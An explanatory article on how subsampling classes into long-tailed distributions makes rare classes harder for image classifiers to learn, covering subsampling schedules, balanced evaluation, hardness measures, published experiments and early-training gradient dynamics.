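# Class-imbalance subsampling: how having fewer examples makes a class harder to learn, and what helps classifiers generalise to rare classes

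## What is exponential subsampling of classes, and what makes an example hard?

Exponential subsampling deliberately makes some classes in a dataset rare. A researcher starts with a dataset that has about the same number of examples in every class, puts the classes in some order, and discards training examples at random until each class (or group of classes) is smaller than the one before it by a constant factor. The researcher then trains a classifier on the remaining examples and compares its performance on the rare and common classes.

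Researchers study subsampled classes because imbalance is common in ordinary data. *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (Buda, Maki and Mazurowski, 2017) gives the example of medical datasets in which one class, such as cancer, can be a thousand times rarer than another. But a naturally rare class usually differs from the common ones in other ways too, and the missing examples are hard to collect, so it is difficult to tell how much the shortage mattered. When researchers subsample a balanced dataset, they choose how many examples each class keeps and still have the discarded ones for comparison.

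### What a classifier outputs

The classifier in nearly all of this work is a neural network that takes an image and outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each class. Suppose there are three classes and a photograph produces logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and −1.0 for truck. The softmax function turns logits $z$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

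The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 10.48, so the probabilities are 0.705 for cat, 0.260 for dog and 0.035 for truck.

Cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the labelled class. The loss is 0.35 if the label is cat, 1.35 if it is dog and 3.35 if it is truck. A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of 2.30 on every example, which is a useful baseline for a network that has learned nothing yet. Standard training lowers the average loss over all training examples. Each example counts equally, so a class with 5,000 images has a hundred times the weight of a class with 50.

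Confidence has two meanings in the literature. Some researchers use it for the probability of the class that the network predicts, which is 0.705 in the example whatever the label is. Others use it for the probability of the labelled class, which is 0.260 if the photograph's label is dog. *Smart Cuts* (2025), a paper on training models to find software vulnerabilities, tracks this second quantity across training. The two numbers are equal when the prediction is right, but when the network is sure of a wrong answer, the first is high and the second is low.

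*Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2019) defines the margin as the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. For the photograph, the margin is 1.0 if the label is cat and −1.0 if the label is dog. A positive margin means the prediction is correct, and the larger it is, the more the logits would have to change to alter the prediction.

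### The schedules

The most widely used schedule comes from Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*. They number the classes from 0 and keep

$$n = n_i\,\mu^{i}$$

training images of class $i$, where $n_i$ is the original number and $\mu$ is a constant between 0 and 1. In practice people choose the imbalance ratio $\rho$, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest, and work back to $\mu$. With $K$ classes of equal original size there are $K-1$ steps from largest to smallest, so $\mu = \rho^{-1/(K-1)}$. That is the form used by Yuan (2026), in *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification*.

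CIFAR-10 is a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs with ten classes and 5,000 training images in each. At a ratio of 100, $\mu = 100^{-1/9} \approx 0.5995$. Starting from 5,000, repeatedly multiplying by the unrounded $\mu$ and then rounding the sizes down gives 5000, 2997, 1796, 1077, 645, 387, 232, 139, 83 and 50. *Identifying and Compensating for Feature Deviation in Imbalanced Deep Learning* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) plots the same sizes for its training set. They total 12,406 images, about a quarter of the original 50,000. This subsampled dataset is called CIFAR-10-LT, for "long-tailed".

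CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of 500 images, so at the same ratio class size falls in 99 small steps, compared with nine large ones in CIFAR-10. Here $\mu$ is about 0.955 and class sizes range from 500 to 5. Yuan counts 10,847 images and a median class size of 50. A class of 50 images is therefore the smallest in CIFAR-10-LT but mid-sized in CIFAR-100-LT, which matters when comparing results for "rare classes" on the two datasets. At a ratio of 10, the smallest class of CIFAR-100-LT still has 49 images, so by Yuan's cut-off (20 images or fewer) the dataset has no rare classes.

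Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, use a coarser schedule, in work that Forouzesh and Thiran published at the SIAM data-mining conference in 2024. They assign each class a hardness level $h$ from 0 to 4 and keep $X/2^h$ of its examples, where $X$ is the size of a full class. Each level has half as many examples per class as the level below it. Their dataset is Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes of small photographs, and they put 40 classes at each level. The total is then

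$$40\left(X + \tfrac{X}{2} + \tfrac{X}{4} + \tfrac{X}{8} + \tfrac{X}{16}\right) = 77.5\,X .$$

They report about 31,000 images, which implies $X = 400$ and class sizes of 400, 200, 100, 50 and 25. A balanced dataset they build from the same source for another experiment has 80,000 images, which is also 400 for each of 200 classes. The imbalance ratio is 16, which is mild next to CIFAR-10-LT, whose rarest class would be at $h = \log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ on this scale. The 40 classes at each level are also split into five groups of eight. The researchers scrambled a different number of labels in each group, because the paper is about telling rare examples from mislabelled ones.

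Other shapes are possible at the same ratio. Buda and colleagues define step imbalance, where all the frequent classes have one size and all the rare classes have another, and linear imbalance, where the size drops by a constant amount from class to class. A step schedule needs a further number besides the ratio, the fraction of classes that are rare. (Buda and colleagues write this fraction as $\mu$, and so do Cao and colleagues, which invites confusion with the decay factor of Cui and colleagues.) On CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 100, with half the classes rare in the step version, the arithmetic comes out like this:

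| Schedule | Images per class, from most to least frequent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | 5000, 2997, 1796, 1077, 645, 387, 232, 139, 83, 50 | 12,406 |
| Linear | 5000, 4450, 3900, 3350, 2800, 2250, 1700, 1150, 600, 50 | 25,250 |
| Step | 5000 for five classes, 50 for the other five | 25,250 |

The ratio alone is therefore an incomplete description of a dataset. Linear imbalance and step imbalance with half the classes rare always have the same total number of examples, so Buda and colleagues compared them to test whether classifiers do worse on subsampled data simply because there is less of it. Performance dropped much more under step imbalance, so the way examples are distributed across classes matters as well as their number. Cao and colleagues' 2019 results on CIFAR-10 also support this. Their baseline, a 32-layer network trained without any correction for imbalance, misclassified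 36.7% of test images under the step schedule and 29.6% under the exponential one, although the step version has twice as many training images. On CIFAR-100, the error rates were almost the same (61.5% and 61.7%). Yuan's 2026 baseline, with the same kind of network and the exponential schedule, misclassifies 60.3% of CIFAR-100 test images, which is close to the 2019 figure.

ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, the long-tailed versions of two much larger image collections, take their class sizes from a Pareto distribution rather than an exponential curve, according to *No One Left Behind* (2023). *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) reports that the largest class in ImageNet-LT has 1,280 images and the smallest has 5, a ratio of 256.

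Subsampling reduces the number of weight updates if the number of epochs (passes through the training data) stays fixed, which can distort a comparison with the full dataset. With batches of 128 images, an epoch has 84 updates on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100 and 390 on the full CIFAR-100. Buda and colleagues held the number of updates constant for this reason.

The other concerns which classes become rare. The formula of Cui and colleagues sets a class's size by its index. CIFAR-10 numbers airplanes 0 and trucks 9, so the formula, taken literally, keeps every airplane image and 50 truck images. Buda and colleagues chose the rare classes at random again for each of 50 repetitions on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-10 they always shrank the classes with the lowest numbers. When the same classes are always rare, rarity is confounded with whatever else is peculiar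 to those classes.

### Why the test set stays balanced

Researchers subsample the training set but not the test set. On CIFAR-10, the classifier trains on between 50 and 5,000 images of each class and is tested on 1,000 new images of each. Formally, Cao and colleagues draw each test example by picking a class uniformly at random and then picking an example from that class. The error rate on this balanced test set is the average of the error rates on the individual classes. If a two-class classifier gets 90% of one class right and 30% of the other, its balanced accuracy is 60%, however many training examples each class had.

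An imbalanced test set would hide the failures on rare classes that the experiment is meant to expose. Buda and colleagues give the standard example of a classifier that always outputs the same class, which is 99% accurate when that class makes up 99% of the cases. The same classifier would be 50% accurate on a balanced test set with two classes.

Keeping the full test set also makes accuracy estimates for rare classes more precise. If the CIFAR-10 test set shrank on the same schedule as the training set, the rarest class would have 10 test images, and one image would move its accuracy by 10 percentage points. For a class that the network gets right half the time, the standard error is about 16 points with 10 images and 1.6 points with 1,000. Scores are also comparable across imbalance ratios, because all the classifiers are tested on the same images.

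The mismatch between training and test class frequencies makes almost every accuracy figure in this field harder to interpret. A network trained with cross-entropy learns how common each class is as well as what its members look like. In CIFAR-10-LT, the largest class makes up 40% of the training images and the smallest 0.4%. Suppose the content of an image is ten times more probable under the smallest class than under the largest. By Bayes' rule, the hundredfold difference in frequency outweighs that evidence, so the largest class is still ten times more probable. Predicting the largest class is therefore correct on data with the training frequencies but a mistake on a balanced test set, even though the network has learned to recognise the evidence in the image.

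Because of this problem, Buda and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve as their main measure. It depends on how well a class's score ranks its own examples above those of other classes, and it does not change when all the scores shift together. Most later work still reports balanced accuracy, so low accuracy on a rare class can mean either that the network cannot recognise its examples, or that it can but still gives other classes higher scores.

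The published accuracies also tend to be slightly high for every method, because papers choose which results to report by test score. Yuan tests after every epoch and reports the best of 200 results, describing this as the standard protocol, and Buda and colleagues kept the best of eight runs on the CIFAR-10 test set. Differences of a fraction of a point between methods are too small to show that one is better.

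### What "hard" means

There is no agreed definition of a hard example. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey of how to choose training data for large language models, acknowledges this and sorts the measures used for ordinary classifiers into five families, based on loss, gradients, uncertainty, repeated training and distance. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) makes a simpler distinction between properties of the data that can be computed without the model in question (such as similarity to other examples, noise and class imbalance) and difficulty that shows up in the model's behaviour.

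Class size is a property of the data, but almost all the evidence that rare examples are hard comes from how models behave on them, namely high loss, low confidence and late learning. Late learning needs a definition, because a network can classify an example correctly, then misclassify it, then get it right again. Suppose that over ten epochs a network misclassifies an image in epochs 1 and 2, gets it right in epoch 3, wrong in epoch 4, and right from epoch 5 on. The image's learning time is 5, the epoch from which the prediction is always correct. Forouzesh and Thiran also record the epoch of the first correct prediction (3 here) and the share of epochs with a correct prediction (0.7). Other researchers count how often an example goes from right to wrong, which happens once here.

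These measures can disagree. Seedat et al. (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, tested 13 of them on eight kinds of hardness in more than 14,000 set-ups and found that each has its own strengths and weaknesses. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a study of why image models do badly in scientific domains, avoids choosing one by rescaling several measures to run from 0 to 1 and averaging them. The average picks up mislabelled, ill-posed and merely unusual images, so a high score doesn't show why an image is hard.

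Forouzesh and Thiran go at the problem from the other end. They create the cause first and then look for the symptom. Class imbalance is one of three causes that they simulate, next to greater variety among the examples of a class and closeness to the decision boundary, the border where a classifier's answer switches from one class to another. They do not present the three as a complete list. The hardness level $h$ is thus a label that the researchers attach to a class before any network trains, and whether a higher $h$ makes examples harder in the measured sense is a separate, empirical matter. (In their experiment loss rose and confidence fell as $h$ went up.)

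They also stress that $h$ is relative. Level 4 means a sixteenth as many examples as level 0 of the same dataset, and it has no meaning outside that dataset. The label noise in their experiment is absolute, because the share of wrong labels in a class, say 10%, doesn't depend on the other classes.

Cui and colleagues write that sample difficulty and class size have no direct connection, but in the same passage they observe that rare classes tend to have higher losses. Whether these claims conflict depends mostly on whether difficulty is a property of the image or of the network classifying it. A photograph of a truck has the same pixels whether the training set contains 49 or 4,999 other trucks, and subsampling changes only the network. The cleanest test of whether subsampling made that photograph harder is therefore to train the network twice, with and without subsampling the class, and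 compare the photograph's loss in each run. Comparing trucks with airplanes in a single run is weaker evidence, since the two classes differ in more than their number of examples.

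## Do examples become harder to learn when their class is subsampled?

On average, subsampling a class makes its examples much harder to learn. Forouzesh and Thiran found that training images from smaller classes ended up with higher loss and lower confidence. Other researchers found that networks learn rare images later and do much worse on new images from rare classes. The direction of the effect is better established than its size, because most of these experiments changed more than the number of images.

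### The hardness-level experiment

Forouzesh and Thiran trained MobileNetV2, a small image network designed for phones, on the 31,000 Tiny ImageNet images that remained after subsampling. Level 0 had 16,000 of these images, and the higher levels had 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000. They started from random weights and trained for 200 epochs with batches of 100 images, for a total of 62,000 updates. After the last epoch, they recorded the loss and confidence (the probability of the predicted class) for every training image.

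Loss rose and confidence fell as the subsampling level went up, even though the network saw every image once per epoch for 200 epochs. Images in smaller classes probably got less help from other images of their class. An update on one photograph of a school bus also makes the network better at recognising other school buses. A photograph in a full class benefits from 399 others, and one in a level-4 class from only 24.

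Loss on the rare images was high and confidence fell, so the network was less sure of its answers on them. If it had confidently put these images into frequent classes, both loss and confidence would have been high.

To test whether the differences between levels could be due to chance, Forouzesh and Thiran used a one-way analysis of variance. It compares the variation between the level averages with the variation among images at the same level:

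$$F = \frac{SS_{\text{between}}/(k-1)}{SS_{\text{within}}/(N-k)}$$

Here $SS$ is a sum of squared deviations, $k$ is the number of levels and $N$ is the number of images. If the level made no difference, $F$ would be close to 1. The reported $F$ was 672 for loss ($p < 10^{-100}$) and 1,519 for confidence ($p$ reported as 0).

These numbers are strong evidence that the levels differ, but they do not measure how much. $F$ grows with the number of images, so a tiny difference gives a huge $F$ in a large enough dataset. It also has no direction, and the upward trend in loss comes from their plot. A better measure of size is the share of the total variance that the level accounts for, which follows from $F$:

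$$\eta^2 = \frac{(k-1)F}{(k-1)F + (N-k)}$$

If the test covered all 31,000 images, class size explains 8% of the variance in loss and 16% of the variance in confidence. Forouzesh and Thiran ran the same test on 80,000 images, varying the diversity of each class instead of its size, and got $F = 234$ for loss, with diversity explaining 1.2% of the variance. The $F$ for class size is about three times as large, but class size explains a share of the variance about seven times as large.

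Even a big gap in loss between levels 0 and 4 can't account for much of the total variance, because over half of the images are at level 0 and only 3% are at level 4. If the average loss rises by the same amount at each level, a share of 8% implies that levels 0 and 4 are about 1.1 within-level standard deviations apart. The corresponding gap for confidence is 1.6. Statisticians conventionally call a gap of 0.8 large.

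Another result in the paper suggests a large gap. When testing ways of finding mislabelled images, Forouzesh and Thiran took a version of this dataset with some wrong labels and split it at the median loss. About 55% of all the correctly labelled images were in the lower-loss half, but only 3% of those at level 4 were. For the two other kinds of hardness they created, the figures were 38% and 46%, so rarity raised the loss far more consistently than lower similarity within a class or closeness to the decision boundary did.

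The p-values are less reliable than the trend. The test assumes independent observations, but images of the same class are similar, and all the losses come from a single training run. The effective sample size is closer to the 200 classes than to the 31,000 images. A more careful test would average the loss within each class and compare the 200 averages.

### Other possible causes of the trend

Forouzesh and Thiran do not say whether the labels were clean when they measured loss and confidence at each level. In the MobileNetV2 runs they describe in detail, between 0 and 40% of each class's labels were wrong, with an average of 20%. Each hardness level had the same mix of noise rates, which seems to rule out label noise as a cause of the trend.

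I don't think it does, because of how they chose the wrong labels.

Each relabelled image got a label drawn evenly from the other classes with the same noise rate, so a small class received about as many wrong images as a big one. The 40 classes with a noise rate of 40% have 6,200 images in total, and 2,480 of those get a new label, or about 62 per class. A level-0 class in this group has 240 correct images and about 60 wrong ones. A level-4 class has 15 correct images and about 63 wrong ones, so about four-fifths of the images with its label show something else. Even at a noise rate of 10%, a level-4 class would have about 22 correct images and 16 wrong ones.

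If the labels were noisy, the images at level 4 were hard to learn partly because their classes contained so many mislabelled images. The 3% figure from the median split certainly comes from noisy data, so it overstates the effect of rarity alone.

A smaller problem is that Forouzesh and Thiran tried only one choice of which classes to make rare. They set the level by class number, with classes 0 to 7 at level 0, classes 8 to 15 at level 1, and so on, repeating every 40 classes. If the classes at level 0 happened to be easy ones, nothing in the experiment would correct for it. Classes do differ in difficulty. *Divide, Weight, and Route* (2025), a paper on training with imbalanced classes, shows that a network can be much less certain about one class than about another of similar size. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) estimates how hard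 each class is in datasets where all classes have the same size, and gives the harder classes more images.

With 40 classes at each level, differences in difficulty between individual classes should mostly average out. If the classes at each level were chosen at random, the average difficulty of a level would vary only about a sixth as much as the difficulty of individual classes ($1/\sqrt{40} \approx 0.16$). Neighbouring class numbers may belong to similar classes, which would make the averaging less effective, but differences in class difficulty alone are still unlikely to produce a steady trend across five levels.

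The same problem is much worse on CIFAR-10-LT, where every class has a different size. Shinde, Shrey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Costs*, measure a class's difficulty by the entropy of the network's predictions for it, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes. They argue that some classes are easy or difficult whatever their size, and describe airplanes as easy (low entropy) and dogs as difficult (high entropy). But in the usual CIFAR-10-LT order, airplanes are the largest class and dogs the sixth largest, so the low entropy for airplanes could come from having more images, from being easy to recognise, or from both.

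Another limitation is that Forouzesh and Thiran measured loss on training images, which the network had already seen 200 times. A network can fit such images almost perfectly without recognising new ones. Yuan's networks reached a training loss near zero on CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100, but classified only 10.8% of rare-class test images correctly. If Forouzesh and Thiran had trained for longer, or with a learning rate higher than their 0.001, the gap in training loss would probably have shrunk. Their result is therefore stronger evidence that networks are slow to fit rare images than that they fail to recognise rare classes. Their test set was clean and balanced, but they report accuracy on it only for all classes together.

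### Rare subclasses with randomised sizes

In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment that controls for inherent difficulty. The 100 classes of CIFAR-100 form 20 superclasses of five, such as large carnivores (bears, leopards, lions, tigers and wolves). They trained a network to name the superclass, and in each superclass they kept 500 images of one subclass, 250 of another, and 125, 64 and 32 of the remaining three. They did this 20 times, choosing at random which subclass got which size and which images to keep, so lions would have been the rarest carnivore in about four runs and the most common in about four others.

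They then split each dataset in half and trained ResNet-9, a nine-layer network, on one half, so the network saw only about 16 images of the rarest subclass in each superclass. Images from rarer subclasses took longer to learn, with a strong correlation between subclass size and learning time. Maini and colleagues show this correlation in a scatter plot but don't give a coefficient, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

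Every superclass has 971 images before the split, so all 20 labels are equally common and the network cannot lower its loss by favouring frequent ones. The rare subclasses must therefore have been slow to learn because the network had few similar images to learn from.

This also means the result doesn't carry over directly to whole classes. When lions are the largest subclass, about 250 photographs of lions can help a model learn to classify a photograph of a tiger, because they share a label. When a whole class is rare, no other class shares its label, and the model is biased towards the frequent labels. The effect on whole classes could well be larger than the one Maini and colleagues saw.

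Learning time is also a noisy measure. When Maini and colleagues repeated training with a different random seed, the learning times of individual images correlated at only 0.52 between the two runs. Averaging over 20 runs removes much of this noise. Learning time also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. When they switched from stochastic gradient descent to Adam, another common optimiser, the network learned images of different difficulty at about the same time. So how much later a network learns rare images depends on the training method as well as the data.

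### Errors on new images

For most purposes, the network needs to recognise images it hasn't seen. Cui and colleagues trained a 32-layer network with ordinary cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at six imbalance ratios and tested it on the full balanced test sets. The errors below come from their paper, and the CIFAR-10 training set sizes are calculated from their formula.

| Imbalance ratio | Training images, CIFAR-10 | Images in the rarest class, CIFAR-10 | Test error, CIFAR-10 | Test error, CIFAR-100 |
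| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (balanced) | 50,000 | 5,000 | 6.61% | 29.07% |
| 10 | 20,400 | 500 | 13.61% | 44.29% |
| 20 | 17,000 | 250 | 17.77% | 48.86% |
| 50 | 14,000 | 100 | 25.19% | 56.15% |
| 100 | 12,400 | 50 | 29.64% | 61.68% |
| 200 | 11,200 | 25 | 34.32% | 65.16% |

When trained at an imbalance ratio of 100, the network misclassifies about 2,300 more of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images than it does after balanced training. The test images and classes are the same in every row of the table, so their inherent difficulty cannot explain the increase.

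The total number of training images also falls from row to row. That alone would raise the error, but it is unlikely to be the main cause at the higher ratios. Between ratios of 50 and 200, the error on CIFAR-10 rises by nine percentage points, while the training set shrinks by only a fifth and the rarest class goes from 100 images to 25.

Yuan (2026) replicated three of the CIFAR-100 results with the same kind of network and three random seeds. The test error was 43.4% at a ratio of 10, 55.9% at 50 and 60.3% at 100. All three are within 1.4 points of the errors Cui and colleagues reported in 2019, and the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.4 points.

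An average over all classes doesn't show where the errors are. Yuan sorted the classes into frequent (more than 100 training images), medium (21 to 100) and rare (20 or fewer). Duggal, Freitas and colleagues (2020), in *ELF*, a paper on a method that lets a network finish with easy images at an early layer, used almost the same groups for ImageNet-LT. These are the test accuracies after plain training, with Yuan's figures at a ratio of 100:

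| Dataset and network | Frequent | Medium | Rare | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100-LT, ResNet-32 | 66.7% | 38.4% | 10.8% | Yuan |
| ImageNet-LT, ResNet-50 | 63.8% | 38.5% | 13.6% | Duggal and colleagues |
| ImageNet-LT, DenseNet-169 | 63.5% | 38.1% | 14.4% | Duggal and colleagues |

The three rows are very similar, although ImageNet-LT has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100-LT and much larger images, and the networks differ too. In each row, the network correctly classifies nearly two-thirds of images from frequent classes but only about one in eight from rare ones. Part of this gap comes from the network's bias towards frequent labels, so not every error on a rare class means that the network can't recognise the image.

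Accuracy on frequent classes rises slightly as the imbalance gets worse. In Yuan's experiment it was 63.3% at an imbalance ratio of 10, 65.3% at 50 and 66.7% at 100. Some of this gain comes from counting a class as frequent if it has more than 100 images, which 69 classes do at a ratio of 10 but only 35 do at 100. Some of it probably also arises because a network that rarely predicts the rare classes mislabels fewer frequent-class images as rare ones. The overall error therefore understates how much accuracy on the rare classes falls.

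### Differences within a class

These results are all averages over many images, and images within a class vary a great deal. Duggal and colleagues plotted how the network's confidence was distributed within rare and frequent classes on CIFAR-10-LT. They paid particular attention to rare-class images with confidence of at least 0.9 and frequent-class images with confidence of at most 0.1.

"Confidence" here must mean the probability of the labelled class. With ten classes, the probability of the predicted class can't fall below 0.1, so a count of images below that threshold would always be zero. A confidence of 0.9 or more therefore means that the network classified the image correctly.

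As expected, the network had low confidence on many rare-class images and was almost certain about many frequent-class images. But it had high confidence on a "considerable proportion" of the rare-class images and very low confidence on some frequent-class images. Duggal and colleagues argue against giving every image in a rare class the same extra weight, because some are already easy.

The plot is weaker evidence because Duggal and colleagues do not say whether it shows training or test images. A network that has fitted its training set is highly confident on nearly all of it, including the rare classes, so high confidence on training images would be little evidence that they are easy. High confidence on test images would mean that the network had learned to recognise some members of a rare class from very few examples. This does happen on ImageNet-LT, where the network correctly classified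 13.6% of the test images from rare classes, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

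## When during training do rare classes fall behind?

Rare classes fall behind in the first few updates. A network trained on imbalanced data usually learns how common each class is before it learns to tell the classes apart, and its loss on rare classes rises during that first stage. How long the network takes to recover depends on the number of updates, the imbalance ratio and the optimiser.

### The first updates

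Gradient descent computes a gradient for every image, averages these gradients and moves the weights against the average. If individual images have gradients of similar size, the largest class of CIFAR-10-LT (40% of the images) contributes a hundred times as much to the average as the smallest (0.4%).

With cross-entropy loss, an image raises the logit of its labelled class in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives that class, and lowers every other logit in proportion to the probability of its class. An untrained network gives each of the ten classes a probability of about 0.1, so each of the 50 images in the smallest class raises that class's logit by about 0.9 (times the learning rate), and each of the other 12,356 images lowers it by about 0.1. Averaged over the dataset, the downward push ($0.996 \times 0.1 = 0.0996$) is about 27 times the upward push ($0.004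 \times 0.9 = 0.0036$). For the largest class, the upward push is about six times the downward one.

The network can't yet distinguish the images, so the smallest class's logit falls for all of them, including the 50 that belong to the class. It stops falling when the two pushes balance, at a probability $q$ with

$$0.004\,(1-q) = 0.996\,q ,$$

which gives $q = 0.004$, the frequency of the class. The same holds for every class. A network that gives the same answer for every image therefore has its lowest possible loss when its probabilities equal the class frequencies.

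At that point the loss on an image is the negative logarithm of its class's frequency. For five of the ten classes:

| Images in class | Share of training set | Loss under uniform guessing | Loss when the network predicts only frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 40.3% | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| 1,796 | 14.5% | 2.30 | 1.93 |
| 1,077 | 8.7% | 2.30 | 2.44 |
| 232 | 1.9% | 2.30 | 3.98 |
| 50 | 0.4% | 2.30 | 5.51 |

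The loss falls for the three largest classes and rises for the other seven. The three largest classes hold 79% of the images, so the average loss per image, which training curves usually plot, falls steadily from 2.30 to 1.64. The loss averaged equally over the ten classes rises from 2.30 to 3.21. The network now puts every image in the largest class, so its accuracy on the other nine is zero. Real networks start to use the content of images before they have finished learning the class frequencies, so their loss on the smallest class may peak below 5.5.

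Further improvement has to come from the images, and here too the rare class is at a disadvantage. Consider only the last layer of the network, which computes each logit as a weighted sum of features. When the predictions equal the class frequencies $\pi_k$, the average update to the weights of class $k$ is proportional to

$$\pi_k\,(\bar{x}_k - \bar{x}),$$

where $\bar{x}_k$ is the average feature vector of the class and $\bar{x}$ that of the whole dataset. The update points in a useful direction, towards whatever distinguishes the class from the average image, but its length is proportional to the class's frequency. If the classes are equally distinctive, the smallest one gets a hundredth of the largest one's update.

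### Why networks learn the frequencies first

This calculation assumes that a network starts out by giving nearly the same answer for every image. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, proved that some simple networks have to do so. They studied linear networks, which have no non-linear steps between layers, because the equations for their training can be solved exactly. The function that such a network computes splits into separate modes, each linking one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs. The strength of a mode grows along an S-shaped curve,

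$$a(t) = \frac{s/d}{1-\left(1-\frac{s}{d\,a_0}\right)e^{-2st/\tau}},$$

where $s$ measures how strongly the two patterns go together in the training data, $d$ measures how strongly the input pattern is present, $a_0$ is the starting strength and $\tau$ depends on the learning rate. The larger $s$ is, the sooner the network learns the mode.

Most networks have bias terms, which are learnable constants added to a layer's output. A bias term acts like an extra input that equals 1 for every example, and this shared input strengthens the mode that links any input to the average label. Rubruck and colleagues proved that, when the data have a certain symmetry, this mode has the largest $s$, so the network learns it first. For ordinary class labels, the average label is the list of class frequencies.

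The same phase appeared in convolutional image networks, whose outputs first approached the average label and then moved away from it. Removing the bias terms did not prevent this, because the component that images share has the same effect as a bias term. The phase disappeared when the researchers placed each class of handwritten digits in a separate part of a larger image, so that the classes had no pixels in common.

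Their main tasks used squared error and hierarchical labels, with no long-tailed classes, so the results are better evidence that the phase exists than of how much it harms rare classes. On balanced data the phase does no harm, because predicting the average label means guessing uniformly, which an untrained network already roughly does.

### When an update makes the rare class worse

Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, call the early fall in rare-class performance the minority initial drop. They explain it by splitting the gradient into one part per class. With two classes, let $g_r$ be the part from the rare class and $g_f$ the part from the frequent class. Gradient descent with a small step size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta(g_r+g_f)$, which changes the rare class's loss by approximately

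$$-\eta\, g_r\cdot(g_r+g_f) = -\eta\,\lVert g_r\rVert^2\,(1 + C\cos\alpha),\qquad C=\frac{\lVert g_f\rVert}{\lVert g_r\rVert},$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two gradients. The rare class's loss falls only if $1 + C\cos\alpha > 0$.

If both gradients have the same length, $C$ is 1 and the condition holds unless they point in exactly opposite directions. If the frequent class's gradient is 60 times as long, the angle between them has to be smaller than about 91 degrees. For the frequent class, $C$ is 1/60, so its loss falls whatever the angle. Early in training, the angle is probably much wider than 91 degrees. An untrained network responds to all images in much the same way, so images of the two classes push the logits in nearly opposite directions.

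As the network fits the frequent class, $g_f$ shrinks. Once the two gradients are similar in length, the rare class's loss can start to fall. Francazi and colleagues therefore expect the time to learn the rare class to grow in proportion to the imbalance ratio. But class size is only one influence on the gradient lengths. A difficult class can also have a long gradient, and later in training $C$ no longer follows the imbalance ratio closely.

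They tested this with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set for every update, on a two-class dataset with a class ratio of 60 to 1. Within the first epoch, the network classified all of the frequent class correctly and none of the rare class. When they divided each class's gradient by its length, which sets $C$ to 1, the rare class's accuracy no longer dropped. After about 200 epochs, the network trained this way passed the best result that plain gradient descent reached in 3,500.

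Small batches bring another problem. A random batch of 128 images from CIFAR-10-LT contains on average about 52 images of the largest class and half an image of the smallest, and about 60% of batches contain none of the smallest. Normalising a gradient fixes its length, but a gradient computed from one or two images can still point in a poor direction. Francazi and colleagues calculate that the useful part of a class's normalised gradient shrinks by an amount inversely proportional to the number of its images in the batch. As this predicts, normalising alone did not prevent the drop in small-batch training. The drop disappeared when they also scaled up the rare class's gradient to make up for the noise, or when they built every batch from equal numbers of images from each class.

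### How long the network takes to catch up

*On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tracked the training loss and accuracy of each class on 30 two-class datasets, mostly small tables of measurements, with imbalance ratios from about 2 to 129. The networks were fully connected and trained for at least 250 epochs. Accuracy on the frequent class reached 99% within three epochs. On most datasets, the rare class's loss rose at first and its training accuracy fell to 0%. Its training accuracy later rose to 100% or close to it, but accuracy on new rare examples stayed lower.

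The drop was small on datasets with ratios of about 10 or less, and a few highly imbalanced datasets did not show it. In one, with a ratio of about 100, the two classes were so well separated that the network learned both at the same speed. The number of rare examples also mattered. A mammography dataset and a bacterial-protein dataset have similar ratios (about 40) and similar separation between classes, but the first has about 260 rare examples and the second has 7. Accuracy on the rare class dropped only on the protein data. This fits the noise argument of Francazi and colleagues, because Mustapha and colleagues set the batch size to between 1/32 and 1/100 of the dataset. A typical mammography batch therefore had at least two rare examples, while most protein batches had none.

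*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) analyses why the recovery takes so long. It writes the training loss as $L = L_1 + L_0$, where $L_1$ comes from the frequent group and $L_0$ from the rare one. Suppose the gradient and curvature of $L_0$ never exceed a small number $\tau$, and the curvature of $L_1$ near its minima is at least $\delta$. Under further technical conditions, every minimum of $L_1$ then has a minimum of $L$ within a distance of $4\tau/\delta$, so a network that has learned only the frequent group has almost the same weights as one that has learned both. Recovery is slow because the frequent group's gradient vanishes near the minimum of $L_1$, and only the rare group's gradient, which is at most $\tau$, still moves the weights.

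Researchers trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks and cars, with the cars reduced to about 3% of the data. They trained it first on the loss from the trucks alone, then on the full loss. The weights moved by only 0.6% of their total length, but this took 469 epochs on average.

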